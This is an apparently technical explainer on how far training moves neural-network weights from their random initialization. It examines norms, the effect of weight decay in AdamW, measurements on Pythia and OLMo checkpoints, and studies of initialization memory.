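Yang and colleagues compared the two regimes in three-layer ReLU networks with widths from 16 to 4,096, trained on 200 small images of airplanes and cars. In the neural tangent parametrization, a hidden layer of width $n$ starts with weights of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and has a learning rate proportional to $1/n$. The relative change in the hidden activations fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as Lee and colleagues had predicted in 2019. The maximal update parametrization uses smaller initial weights in the output layer and larger learning rates for the hidden layers. With it, the relative change stayed roughly the same at every width. Both setups reached a training loss near zero.

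Ordinary image classifiers can also stay close to their starting weights. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018), in *Layer rotation*, measured each layer's rotation as the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between its weights and their initial values. When they made the layers rotate slowly, the networks classified almost all training images correctly after very little total rotation. But these networks did worse on new images, with differences in test accuracy of up to 30 percentage points.

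Pretraining a language model is far from lazy training, at least in the directions that change most. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied Pythia-410M, a language model with published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. In every type of weight matrix in the block they examined, the input directions with the largest singular values already overlapped clearly with the main directions of variation in the activations after 1,000 updates. There was no such overlap at initialization. A lazy update would be too weak to produce the largest singular values in a wide matrix.

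### A large change in a few directions

Feature learning changes the hidden activations substantially, but it need not replace most of each weight matrix, because of the difference between two norms. The Frobenius norm is the matrix norm used so far, and its square also equals the sum of the squared singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value.

Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries start with variance 1/4,096. The squared entries add up to about 4,096, so the Frobenius norm is 64. The largest singular value is about 2. Now let training add a matrix of rank 64 whose singular values are at most 2. Its Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{64 \times 4} = 16$. If the update is orthogonal to the initial matrix, it supplies at most

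$$\frac{256}{4096 + 256} \approx 5.9\%$$

of the combined squared norm. The coefficient $r$ of the initial matrix is still 1, and the cosine similarity between the initial and final matrices is at least 0.97.

The update can nevertheless dominate the layer's output for the inputs that matter. The initial matrix roughly preserves the length of a typical vector, so if an activation vector lies along an input direction in which the update has a singular value of 2, the update contributes an output about twice as long as the initial matrix does. An update whose nonzero singular values are all 2 would need rank 1,024 to match the initial matrix in squared norm.

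Yang and colleagues derive the general rule behind this comparison. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, they require

$$\lVert W \rVert_* \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert \Delta W \rVert_* \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the spectral norm, $\Delta W$ is a training update and $\sim$ means equal up to a factor that does not depend on width. Activations with entries of typical size 1 have length $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ on the way in and should have length $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$ on the way out, so the matrix has to scale them by the ratio of the two. For features to change by a comparable amount, the update has to scale them by about that ratio as well.

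The spectral norm is the right measure for the update because the gradient for a single example is $\delta a^\top$. The activation vector $a$ lies along the only input direction of this update, so the update acts on $a$ with its full spectral norm. Updates from batches involve more directions but are still concentrated in a few. Yang and colleagues computed the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, for gradient steps in networks with 300 neurons per hidden layer. It stayed below 10 even with large batches, although the maximum possible was 300.

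For a square hidden matrix of width $n$, the sizes grow or shrink with width as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial matrix | $1$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Rank-one update with feature learning | $1$ | $1$ | $1/n$ |
| Rank-one update with the tangent parametrization | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n^{3/2}$ |

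As networks get wider, individual weights move less during training, even when the network learns features. In the airplane and car experiment, under the maximal update parametrization, the relative change in the weights stayed about constant with width when measured by the spectral norm but could still fall when measured by the Frobenius norm. A small relative change in the Frobenius measure is therefore not evidence of lazy training.

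How far training moves a weight matrix affects what someone can learn from its raw values. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the total change is small in Frobenius norm compared with the initial matrix, the initialization dominates statistics computed from the singular values. Subtracting one checkpoint from another removes the initial matrix and leaves only the changes made between them, provided weight decay has not shrunk the initial matrix between the two.

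### Noise, initial scale and weight decay

The result for the 4,096-wide matrix depends on the matrix's initial scale. The language model OLMo 2 initializes every parameter with a standard deviation of 0.02, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). At this width, that gives a Frobenius norm of 82, and the same update would account for 3.7 percent of the combined squared norm. With the standard deviation of $1/n$ that Hang and colleagues tested, the initial matrix would have a Frobenius norm of 1, and the update would account for 99.6 percent. The spectral condition does not specify constant factors, so a real network could have singular values far above 2.

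A more serious limitation is that training takes many steps on noisy batches, and each step can add a small change in nearly every direction. Suppose that Adam moves each weight by 0.0001 per step, with random and independent signs, for 100,000 steps. A typical weight ends up $0.0001 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 0.032$ from its starting value, which is only about 0.016 in size. The accumulated noise would have full rank and would make up 80 percent of the combined squared norm of the noise and the starting weights. In practice the noise should be smaller, because the loss counteracts it along directions that the data use and the learning rate usually falls during training. Still, the sum of 100,000 low-rank updates need not have low rank.

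In this example, two measures of how much of the initialization is left also give different results. The cosine similarity between the initial and final matrices would be only 0.44, but $r$ would still be about 1, because random steps don't tend to cancel the initial weights. Weight decay that only shrank the matrix would do the opposite, leaving the cosine at 1 but reducing $r$ to the cumulative decay factor, which is the product of all the shrinkage factors in the run. The calculations so far assume no decay, but the Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps with a decay setting of 0.1, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026).

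### Comparisons with the initial checkpoint

Anyone can compare Pythia's initial and final weights directly, because its checkpoints are public. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists 154 of them from a single run, beginning with the untrained network at step 0. A limited literature search found no published comparison of this kind, broken down by layer and matrix type, for Pythia, OLMo or a newer public language model. One may exist, but the available evidence covers only small networks, indirect measures or special parts of such models.

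The most precise result is for weights that receive no gradient. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined variants of Pythia-160M. The embedding matrix, which stores a vector of weights for each token, has some padding rows that correspond to no token in the training data. In three models, each of these rows at the end of training had a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 with the same row at step 1. Only weight decay had changed them, so they were still their initial values, scaled down. This result doesn't show how far training moves weights that receive gradients.

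Tang and colleagues also found that the step-0 files for the three variants, which the developers released as "weight-seed" models, contain the wrong starting weights. The weights in these files are unrelated to those at step 1, which are identical to those of the original Pythia-160M and are the ones the models descend from. Comparing the final weights with step 0 would therefore give a coefficient near zero and wrongly suggest that training had erased the initialization. The other variants they checked, the "full-seed" and "data-seed" models, do have the initializations their developers described.

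The same models show that small disturbances can matter a lot over a long run. The weight-seed models had the same starting weights and data order as the original, but their Adam running averages apparently retained a different first gradient. By the end of training, they were about as far from the original as models that had seen the data in a different order. This is consistent with long runs adding changes specific to each run, although the comparison is between finished models and doesn't measure how far each moved from its starting weights.

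*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) trained a small language model whose embeddings for some words were initialized from images. Over 100 million words of training, the cosine similarity between these embeddings and their starting values fell from 1.00 to about 0.15. If the learned part is orthogonal to the starting vector, the starting vector then accounts for about 2 percent of the embedding's squared norm. Embeddings of words that occur in the data can therefore move almost completely away from their starting values, though these embeddings did not start at random.

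In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) conclude that most weights keep their initial sign during training. They trained a 12-layer language model on synthetic data for 5,000 steps and measured the share of weights whose sign differed from the initial one. This share rose early in training but generally stayed well below one half, the value expected for unrelated matrices.

Most weights can keep their initial sign even if little else of the initialization remains. If the initial and final weights follow a joint normal distribution with cosine similarity $c$, the share of weights that change sign is $\arccos(c)/\pi$. This share is about 8 percent for the rank-64 update above and 35 percent for the noise example. Nearly two thirds of the weights in the noise example would therefore keep their sign, even though the initial matrix accounts for only a fifth of the squared norm.

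Sakai and Ichikawa report that signs become more stable in larger models, up to 12.9 billion parameters. But those runs lasted only 1,000 steps, each on one sequence of 64 characters from a small Shakespeare text, so they are weak evidence about full pretraining. Sakai and Ichikawa also prove that repeated sign changes become exponentially rare if single updates are small and weights that have moved away from zero seldom return. However, one change is enough to lose the initial sign, and their general bound on how often a weight first comes near zero depends on how far the weight could travel in total. The bound rules out almost nothing for these runs, because 1,000 steps of about 0.0003 could move a weight by 0.3, which is 15 times the initial standard deviation.

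The evidence on how far different types of matrix move is also indirect. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) measured Frobenius distances from initialization in transformers. These networks alternate between attention, which combines information from different positions in a sequence, and fully connected blocks, which process each position separately. With ordinary supervised training, the fully connected blocks accounted for most of the change in norm, and the attention matrices moved less. Training first on the inputs without labels generally moved the weights much further, so the distance depends on the training objective as well as the architecture.

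In BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, Staats and colleagues found that the singular values of the query matrices, which help determine where attention goes, departed further from the distribution for random matrices than those of the attention-output matrices. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most singular values in the trained networks it studied stayed close to their distribution at initialization. Neither result shows that the original random weights survived, because a newly drawn random matrix of the same scale has the same distribution of singular values.

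Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's older study is still the most systematic comparison by layer. It covers convolutional image classifiers on five tasks. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the layers stopped rotating before their cosine distance from initialization reached 1, even after extensive tuning of the learning rate. With weight decay added, all the layers reached a distance of 1, meaning their final weights had no overall alignment with the initial ones.

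## How weight decay removes the initial weights

In Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's image classifiers, every layer reached a cosine distance of 1 from its initial weights only when training used weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the initial weights by a known fraction at each step, regardless of the data. The training settings are therefore enough to calculate how much of the initial values remains in weights that receive no gradient, and to roughly estimate it for the others.

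Practitioners use weight decay for other reasons, and removing the initialization is a side effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models pretrained with more weight decay gain more from later training, so a model that is worse after pretraining can end up better.

### The cumulative decay factor

Many large language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that Loshchilov and Hutter introduced. At each step it shrinks every weight slightly and then subtracts Adam's normalized gradient, here called $u_t$:

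$$w_t = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\, w_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. After two steps, the weight is

$$w_2 = (1 - \eta_2\lambda)(1 - \eta_1\lambda)\, w_0 - (1 - \eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1 u_1 - \eta_2 u_2.$$

Each later step multiplies everything already in the weight by one more factor. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write out the result for a whole run:

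$$w_T = D\, w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t\, \eta_t u_t, \qquad D = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda),$$

where $D_t$ is the product of only those factors that come after step $t$. $D$ is the cumulative decay factor. Since $\eta_t\lambda$ is usually below 0.0001, each factor is almost exactly $e^{-\eta_t\lambda}$, so

$$D \approx e^{-\lambda A},$$

where $A$ is the accumulated learning rate, as before. The order of the learning rates doesn't matter, only their sum. To bring $D$ down to 1 percent, $\lambda A$ has to reach 4.6.

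For a weight that never receives a gradient, the residue coefficient $r$ equals $D$. For other weights, $r$ also includes any overlap between the updates and the initial matrix. Where the data vary a lot, the gradients usually cancel the initial values much faster than decay does, and $r$ falls below $D$. But training can strengthen a neuron that started in a useful direction, which would raise $r$ above $D$.

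The formula assumes that the software multiplies the decay setting by the learning rate, as PyTorch and other major libraries do. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that the original AdamW paper used a different form, so readers can interpret a paper's decay value only if they know which form the paper used.

### Two recipes and some real models

Many language models, including Llama and Pythia, are trained with a learning rate that rises briefly to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that peak, according to *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). During the fall, the learning rate averages 55 percent of the peak.

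With a decay of 0.1, a peak rate of 0.0003 and 250,000 steps,

$$\lambda A = 0.1 \times 0.0003 \times 0.55 \times 250{,}000 \approx 4.1,$$

so $D$ is about 1.6 percent. Most of the shrinkage happens early, while the rate is high, and $D$ is already down to 4.3 percent halfway through. With a decay of 0.01, a peak of 0.00012 and 143,000 steps, $\lambda A$ is only 0.094, and 91 percent of the initial weights remain.

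The 250,000-step recipe uses the peak learning rate and weight decay that *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) lists for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and several other models of about that size. How much of its initial weights each model retains also depends on how many steps it was trained for.

The 91 percent recipe matches the same work's settings for Pythia-6.9B, but its decay value is probably wrong. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, released a configuration file for Pythia-12B that has the same peak learning rate and number of steps but a decay of 0.1. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* also gives 0.1 for the Pythia models it covers, which have up to 410 million parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) confirms that the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak at every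 model size, so the 55 percent average applies to the whole family. The peak rates for the largest models are in EleutherAI's *pythia 12b* model card.

| Model | Peak learning rate | $D$ if decay was 0.1 | $D$ if decay was 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.001 | 0.04% | 46% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0006 | 0.9% | 62% |
| Pythia-410M and 1B | 0.0003 | 9% | 79% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.00016 | 28% | 88% |
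| Pythia-6.9B and 12B | 0.00012 | 39% | 91% |

The public checkpoints of Pythia-160M can be used to check whether its weight decay was 0.1 or 0.01. The padding rows in its embedding matrix, which Tang and colleagues examined, receive no gradient, so $D$ is the length of one of these rows at the end of training divided by its length at the start. This ratio should be about 0.009 if the decay was 0.1 and about 0.62 if it was 0.01.

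The larger Pythia models keep more of their initialization because they trained for the same number of steps at lower learning rates. The same would happen in any model family where the learning rate falls with width and the weight decay setting stays fixed. Wang and Aitchison recommend raising the weight decay setting in proportion to width, which would keep $D$ the same at every size.

OLMo-2-1B, a model from 2025, is at the other extreme. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, report that it was trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004 for 1,907,359 steps. The learning rate was still at 18.6 percent of its peak when training ended. Even if it had been that low throughout, $D$ would be under one in a million. With the actual schedule, $D$ is about $10^{-22}$, so decay has removed the direct contribution of the starting values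 from every weight it applies to.

Bordt and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for three runs. A model with 124 million parameters still had a clearly visible part of its initial weights at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, weight decay had reduced the updates from the first 40 percent of training to almost nothing, and in Llama 3 405B it had done the same to those from the first 10 percent. The Llama calculation assumes a weight decay of 0.1. The initial weights of both models shrank even more than these updates, because they decayed from the start of training.

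### Early training still matters

Even when $D$ is near zero, the trained network can still depend on the initial weights $w_0$, because every $u_t$ in the sum depends on the weights at step $t$, which depended on $w_0$. Bordt and colleagues likewise point out that training examples from early in a run influence the path of all later training, even after their direct contribution is gone.

They therefore tested how well the factor predicts forgetting. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of the 124-million-parameter model, some 144 times, and then continued training it on other text at four decay settings. At each setting, the model's advantage on the repeated questions disappeared faster than the cumulative decay factor predicted. Stronger decay sped up forgetting so much that the experiment covered about 120 steps at the strongest setting and 62,500 at the weakest.

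The model also forgot without any decay, since new gradients can overwrite old ones. That limits what the experiment implies about initial weights, because gradients can overwrite initial weights only in directions that the data use, and only decay removes them in unused directions.

### Weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison rewrite the AdamW step for a constant learning rate as

$$w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_{t-1} + \eta\lambda\, q_t, \qquad q_t = -\frac{u_t}{\lambda}.$$

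This is the formula for an exponential moving average, in which each step replaces a small fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the old value with a new one. The weights are an average of roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates, rescaled by $1/\lambda$. At its average learning rate, the 250,000-step recipe has a timescale of about 61,000 steps, so the run lasts four timescales. The recipe with a decay of 0.01 has a timescale of 1.5 million steps, more than ten times the length of its run, so the starting value has barely decayed by the end.

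In experiments with image classifiers and a small language model, Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale was a roughly constant number of passes through the data, so the best decay setting was lower with more data. If practitioners followed this rule and kept the number of passes the same, a longer run would not remove more of the initialization. A run of four timescales leaves about 2 percent whether it takes ten thousand steps or a million. However, as Bergsma and colleagues note, language model developers typically use a decay of 0.1, so longer runs do remove more.

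Bergsma and colleagues also argue that stronger decay is a poor way to move a network away from its starting point. It lowers $D$, but it also makes each $q_t$ smaller, which shrinks the learned part of the weights. A higher learning rate lowers $D$ without this shrinkage. They recommend lowering the learning rate linearly from its peak to zero. This schedule has a slightly lower average rate, so it would leave 2.4 percent of the initial weights in the 250,000-step recipe instead of 1.6 percent.

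### Noise in place of the initialization

While decay shrinks the starting values, noisy updates add new random values. Nakatsuka and Kubo use an existing random-walk model to work out where the two effects balance. If the updates are mostly noise with a typical size of 1 and have no correlation with the weight, each step adds $\eta^2$ to the weight's mean square and removes about $2\eta\lambda$ times its current value. The two are equal when the typical weight is

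$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}.$$

For OLMo-2-1B near its peak learning rate, $b$ is about 0.044. Between steps 70,000 and 300,000, the typical entry of the model's weight matrices was 0.80 to 0.98 times $b$, or about twice the initial standard deviation of 0.02. By step 100,000, weight decay had shrunk the initial values to about 2 percent of their original size. If the rest of each matrix is unrelated to what remained of the initial values, that remainder made up about 0.01 percent of the matrix's squared norm at that step.

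A trained matrix can therefore contain a lot of randomness that does not come from the initialization, and distinguishing it from leftover initialization requires comparing the matrix with the saved initial weights.

In the larger Pythia models, more of the randomness may be left over from initialization. The Weibull paper fits each weight matrix with a scale parameter that measures the typical size of its entries. In Pythia-6.9B, this parameter rose from 0.0022 to 0.0130 for the attention-output matrices. With $D$ at 39 percent, the initial values would make up about 0.4 percent of the final squared norm. The input matrices of the fully connected blocks started with a scale about eight times larger, about 0.017, and ended at nearly the same scale, so the initial values would make up roughly 16 percent of their final squared norm. Both estimates assume that the updates don't overlap with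 the starting matrix, which nobody appears to have checked for this model. They suggest that the amount of residue can differ widely between matrices in the same network, even with the same decay factor.

### Directions in which the data vary little

For the linear neuron trained with squared error, the residue along a direction with mean squared input $s$ faded at rate $s$ without decay. Decay adds a second term to each step:

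$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta s\,(w_t - w^*) - \eta\lambda\, w_t.$$

The weight stops changing when $s(w^* - w) = \lambda w$, so it settles at

$$w_\infty = \frac{s}{s + \lambda}\, w^*.$$

The distance to this value shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta(s+\lambda)$ at each step. After an accumulated learning rate of $A$, the weight still contains a fraction $e^{-(s+\lambda)A}$ of its initial value. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the accumulated rate of the 250,000-step recipe, 41, the results are:

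| Mean squared input $s$ | Residue without decay | Residue with decay | Where the weight settles with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 91% of target |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.03% | 50% of target |
| 0.01 | 66% | 1.1% | 9% of target |
| 0.000001 | 99.996% | 1.6% | 0.001% of target |

Weight decay makes the greatest difference in the weakest directions, which would otherwise keep almost all of their random starting value. With decay, they lose that value about as fast as a direction with no data, and they learn almost nothing. For directions in the middle of the table, decay removes much of what the neuron could have learned along with what remains of its starting value.

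These figures are for plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradients, so $s$ no longer sets the learning speed, but a weight that never receives a gradient still shrinks by exactly $D$ under AdamW.

### Decoupled decay and L2 inside Adam

AdamW's decay is *decoupled*: it acts on the weight directly, without going through Adam's running averages. The older method, L2 regularization, adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient. The two methods are identical in plain gradient descent, but in Adam they have very different effects on unused weights.

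With L2 regularization, a weight that receives no gradient from the data still has the gradient $\lambda w$. Adam divides this gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels $\lambda$, so the weight moves toward zero by about one learning rate per step unless $\lambda w$ is as small as the constant in Adam's denominator.

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, L2 regularization under Adam would bring a weight of 0.02 to zero in 67 steps if each step moved the weight by the full learning rate. The final steps are smaller if Adam's running averages change slowly and still reflect earlier, larger gradients, but a few hundred steps are enough. Decoupled decay with a coefficient of 0.1 removes only 0.2 percent of the weight in 67 steps and needs about 23,000 steps to halve it.

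Adam divides the L2 term by the size of a weight's gradients, so a weight with large gradients from the data hardly decays, while decoupled decay shrinks it by the same fraction as any other weight.

How much of the initialization remains visible in a trained network's weights therefore depends on the optimizer. After training on MNIST with Adam and an L2 penalty, the weights on pixels that are always black would be practically zero, whereas with AdamW they would keep their initial random pattern at a smaller scale.

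The Pythia-12B configuration file lists the optimizer only as "Adam", without specifying whether the weight decay was L2 or decoupled. L2 would have moved large and small entries in the padding rows toward zero at about the same speed, changing each row's direction. Tang and colleagues found that the padding rows in Pythia-160M kept their direction almost perfectly, as expected under decoupled decay.

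### Parameters that developers exempt

Developers often exempt some parameters from weight decay. For those, $D$ is 1, and only gradients can remove the starting values. Pythia exempted its biases and normalization parameters, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability*, and Wang and Aitchison did not decay the normalization layers in their experiments either. These exemptions add little leftover randomness, because biases usually start at 0 and normalization gains, which rescale a layer's output, usually start at 1.

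OLMo 2's developers did the opposite. They decayed the gains but exempted the input embeddings, which start at random values, to make training more stable. Nakatsuka and Kubo tracked one gain in the first attention block of the 1B model. If it started at 1, decay alone would have brought it to about 0.67 after 10,000 steps, 0.20 after 40,000 and 0.002 after 150,000. The measured values were 0.58, 0.15 and 0.055. The first two are close to the prediction, and the last is close to $b$, the level at which noise balances the decay.

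The embeddings instead grew, with the typical entry rising from 0.020 at initialization to 0.102 after 100,000 steps and 0.153 after 300,000. If the updates were unrelated to the starting values, $r$ would still be about 1 after 300,000 steps, but the initial embeddings would make up only 1.7 percent of the squared norm. Rows for rare tokens grow less, so the initial values make up a larger share of those rows.

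Nakatsuka and Kubo trained small networks with and without decay on the embeddings to confirm that the exemption caused the growth. Without decay, the rows for frequent tokens reached 2.6 to 3 times $b$ and were still growing, while with decay they stayed within about 5 percent of $b$. Decaying the embeddings also raised the pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats, so the exemption has a benefit as well as a drawback.

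### Layers followed by normalization

Many layers feed into a normalization step that rescales their output to a fixed size, so doubling or halving all the weights of such a layer doesn't change what the network computes. Weight decay alone could therefore shrink the initial matrix to a thousandth of its size without affecting the network's output.

For these layers, only the size of the initial part relative to the learned part matters. Decay shrinks both parts, but updates replenish only the learned part, so this ratio falls. The ratio can also fall without decay, because the weights tend to grow. Rescaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, and a plain gradient step can only make the vector longer.

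Wang and Aitchison prove a related result for networks whose outputs don't change when all their weights are rescaled. Suppose one training run has half the initial scale and learning rate of another, but twice the weight decay and twice the small constant in Adam's denominator. The weights in the first run are then half as large at every step, and the two networks always give the same outputs. The product $\eta\lambda$, $D$ and the share of the initialization are also the same in both runs. Together, these changes therefore halve the residue in absolute terms without affecting the network's outputs.

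### Cleanup in grokking

Weight decay also removes things the network has learned. The best-known example comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer learning addition modulo 113 first memorized the training examples, then gradually formed a general method alongside the memorized answers. In a final phase, which they called cleanup, weight decay removed the memorized answers, and the error on new data dropped sharply.

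The network trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Cleanup began after about 9,400 steps, when $D$ was already below 0.01 percent and the initial weights had mostly gone. The cleanup phase is therefore an example of decay removing an obsolete solution rather than leftover initialization.

Kumar and colleagues later showed that grokking doesn't require weight decay. They produced it without decay in networks that started in the lazy regime and began to learn features only late in training. The error on new data fell as the features changed, although nothing was shrinking the initial weights.

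## What trained networks still show of their initialization

The random initialization can affect what a trained network computes even when the coefficient $r$ is close to zero. For example, the loss $a^2 + (b^2 - 1)^2$ on two weights $a$ and $b$ is lowest at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Gradient descent with small steps goes from $(1, 0.01)$ to $(0, 1)$ and from $(1, -0.01)$ to $(0, -1)$. In both runs $r$ is about 0.01, because the final weights are almost perpendicular to the initial ones, but the small difference between the starting points determines which solution training reaches. If the predictions on new inputs are proportional to $b$, the two runs give opposite predictions.

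### The scale of the initial weights

Researchers measure this kind of influence by training the same network from different starts and comparing the results. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues did this for ResNet-9, a convolutional classifier with 6.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They drew each initial weight with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and tried 25 values of $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 2.5. Combining these scales with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds gave 6,250 networks. They trained each for 300 passes through the data with an initial learning rate of 0.001. They call the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales *initialization memory*.

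With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and batches of 128 images, training accuracy was above 99.5 percent at every scale, but test accuracy fell from about 85 percent at the smallest scale to about 59 percent at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam used no weight decay, so decay doesn't explain its small gap. Momentum reduced SGD's gap from 22.8 to 10.9 points with batches of 16 but barely reduced it with batches of 128.

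The large gap under SGD probably comes from the size of each step relative to the weights. These networks use batch normalization, so multiplying a normalized layer's weights by 25 hardly changes its output but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Each SGD step then rotates the weight vector 625 times less. Starting at a scale of 2.5 instead of 0.1 is therefore much like dividing the learning rate by 625. Adam cancels the size of the gradient, so its factor is only about 25. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's classifiers also had poor test accuracy when their layers rotated slowly. Part of the measured memory may therefore come from slow training rather than from the initial network's preference for certain functions.

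Longer training barely changed the gap. Das and colleagues ran SGD for 5,000 passes at a constant learning rate, with one seed and five of the scales. With batches of 16, the gap was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 passes, and with batches of 128 it stayed near 26. A network that already fits almost every training image has very small gradients, so extra passes change little.

Higher learning rates and L2 regularization narrowed the gap. With both set to 0.01, it fell to 0.3 points at both batch sizes. A standard tuned recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images, reached 94.2 percent test accuracy and a gap of 0.0 points with batches of 128, but Das and colleagues compared only the two extreme scales for that recipe.

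Two networks with equal accuracy can still compute different functions, since each can misclassify different images. The experiment varies the scale of the random weights and averages over individual draws, so it cannot show whether any trace of a particular draw remains after training. It covers no language models. Deeper image classifiers behaved differently. ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 had gaps of 24.2 and 20.4 points under SGD with batches of 128, but at large initialization scales they often failed to fit even the training images.

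### Three clocks of forgetting

Since the number of passes was a poor guide to forgetting, Das and colleagues propose three other clocks:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \eta_t^2, \qquad \lambda \sum_t \eta_t, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t.$$

The first applies to SGD with batches of size $B$, the second to L2 regularization and the third to Adam and similar methods. They illustrate the clocks with a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Suppose that the product $ab$ should be 2, with loss $(ab - 2)^2$. Writing $e = 2(ab - 2)$, a gradient step changes $a$ by $-\eta e b$ and $b$ by $-\eta e a$. Working out the squares gives

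$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 e^2)\,(a^2 - b^2).$$

With infinitely small steps, $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. Training from $(1.75, 0.25)$, where the difference is 3, ends at $(2, 1)$, while training from $(1, 1)$, where it is 0, ends at about $(1.41, 1.41)$. Both final pairs solve the task, but they differ because $a^2 - b^2$ differed at initialization. Steps of ordinary size $\eta$ shrink the difference, but only in proportion to $\eta^2$. Small batches make it shrink faster because their noise, whose variance is proportional to $1/B$ for batch size $B$, keeps the error $e$ away from zero.

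L2 regularization shrinks both weights directly, in proportion to $\eta\lambda$. Its clock is the exponent $\lambda A$ of the cumulative decay factor.

Adam breaks the balance in proportion to $\eta$ itself, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, but the weights can still reflect their initialization. In a simplified version of Adam where every step moves $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, $a - b$ stays at 1.5. Training from $(1.75, 0.25)$ then ends at about $(2.35, 0.85)$, and the difference of squares grows from 3 to 4.8. The third clock therefore measures how fast Adam can change such a quantity, and the change need not be towards zero.

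The results for SGD without momentum or regularization provide a rough check of the first clock. The values below use the initial learning rate throughout, as Das and colleagues do in their estimates.

| Learning rate | Batch size | First clock | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
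| 0.1 | 128 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 469 | 4.5 |

The gaps are in nearly the predicted order, and settings with similar clock values have similar gaps. But the gap shrinks much more slowly than an exponential would, since increasing the clock value a hundredfold, from 4.7 to 469, only halves it. The networks in the last row also averaged only 91 percent training accuracy, so their gap may be small partly because they trained badly at every scale.

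The second clock tracks the gap better. Three settings with clock values between 0.75 and 0.94 gave gaps of 16.0, 17.4 and 18.5 points, although their learning rates and L2 settings differed by a factor of ten and their batch sizes by a factor of eight. A setting with a clock value of 4.7 and a batch size of 128 gave a gap of 0.9 points. Das and colleagues treat the clocks as a way to organize their results, and prove the underlying statements only for linear networks.

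### Token preferences before training

An untrained language model can already favour one token, and which token it favours can depend on the individual random draw of its weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded each model's top prediction for the next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an even spread would give each token about 0.002 percent of the predictions. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token received 10.2 percent. With another seed, the model favoured a different token, even though Li and colleagues kept the token embeddings the same and redrew only the weights in between.

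The preference starts in the fully connected blocks. Suppose that two unrelated inputs each give a neuron a standard normal sum $z$. The ReLU output $\max(0, z)$ has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square $1/2$. Because the outputs are never negative, the two activation vectors overlap, and their expected cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

The next random matrix maps this shared component to a direction that depends only on the random weights. Li and colleagues prove that the similarity approaches 1 as the number of such blocks grows, in a simplified network without normalization or residual connections (which add a block's input to its output). The similarity stays at 0 with tanh, an activation function that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically.

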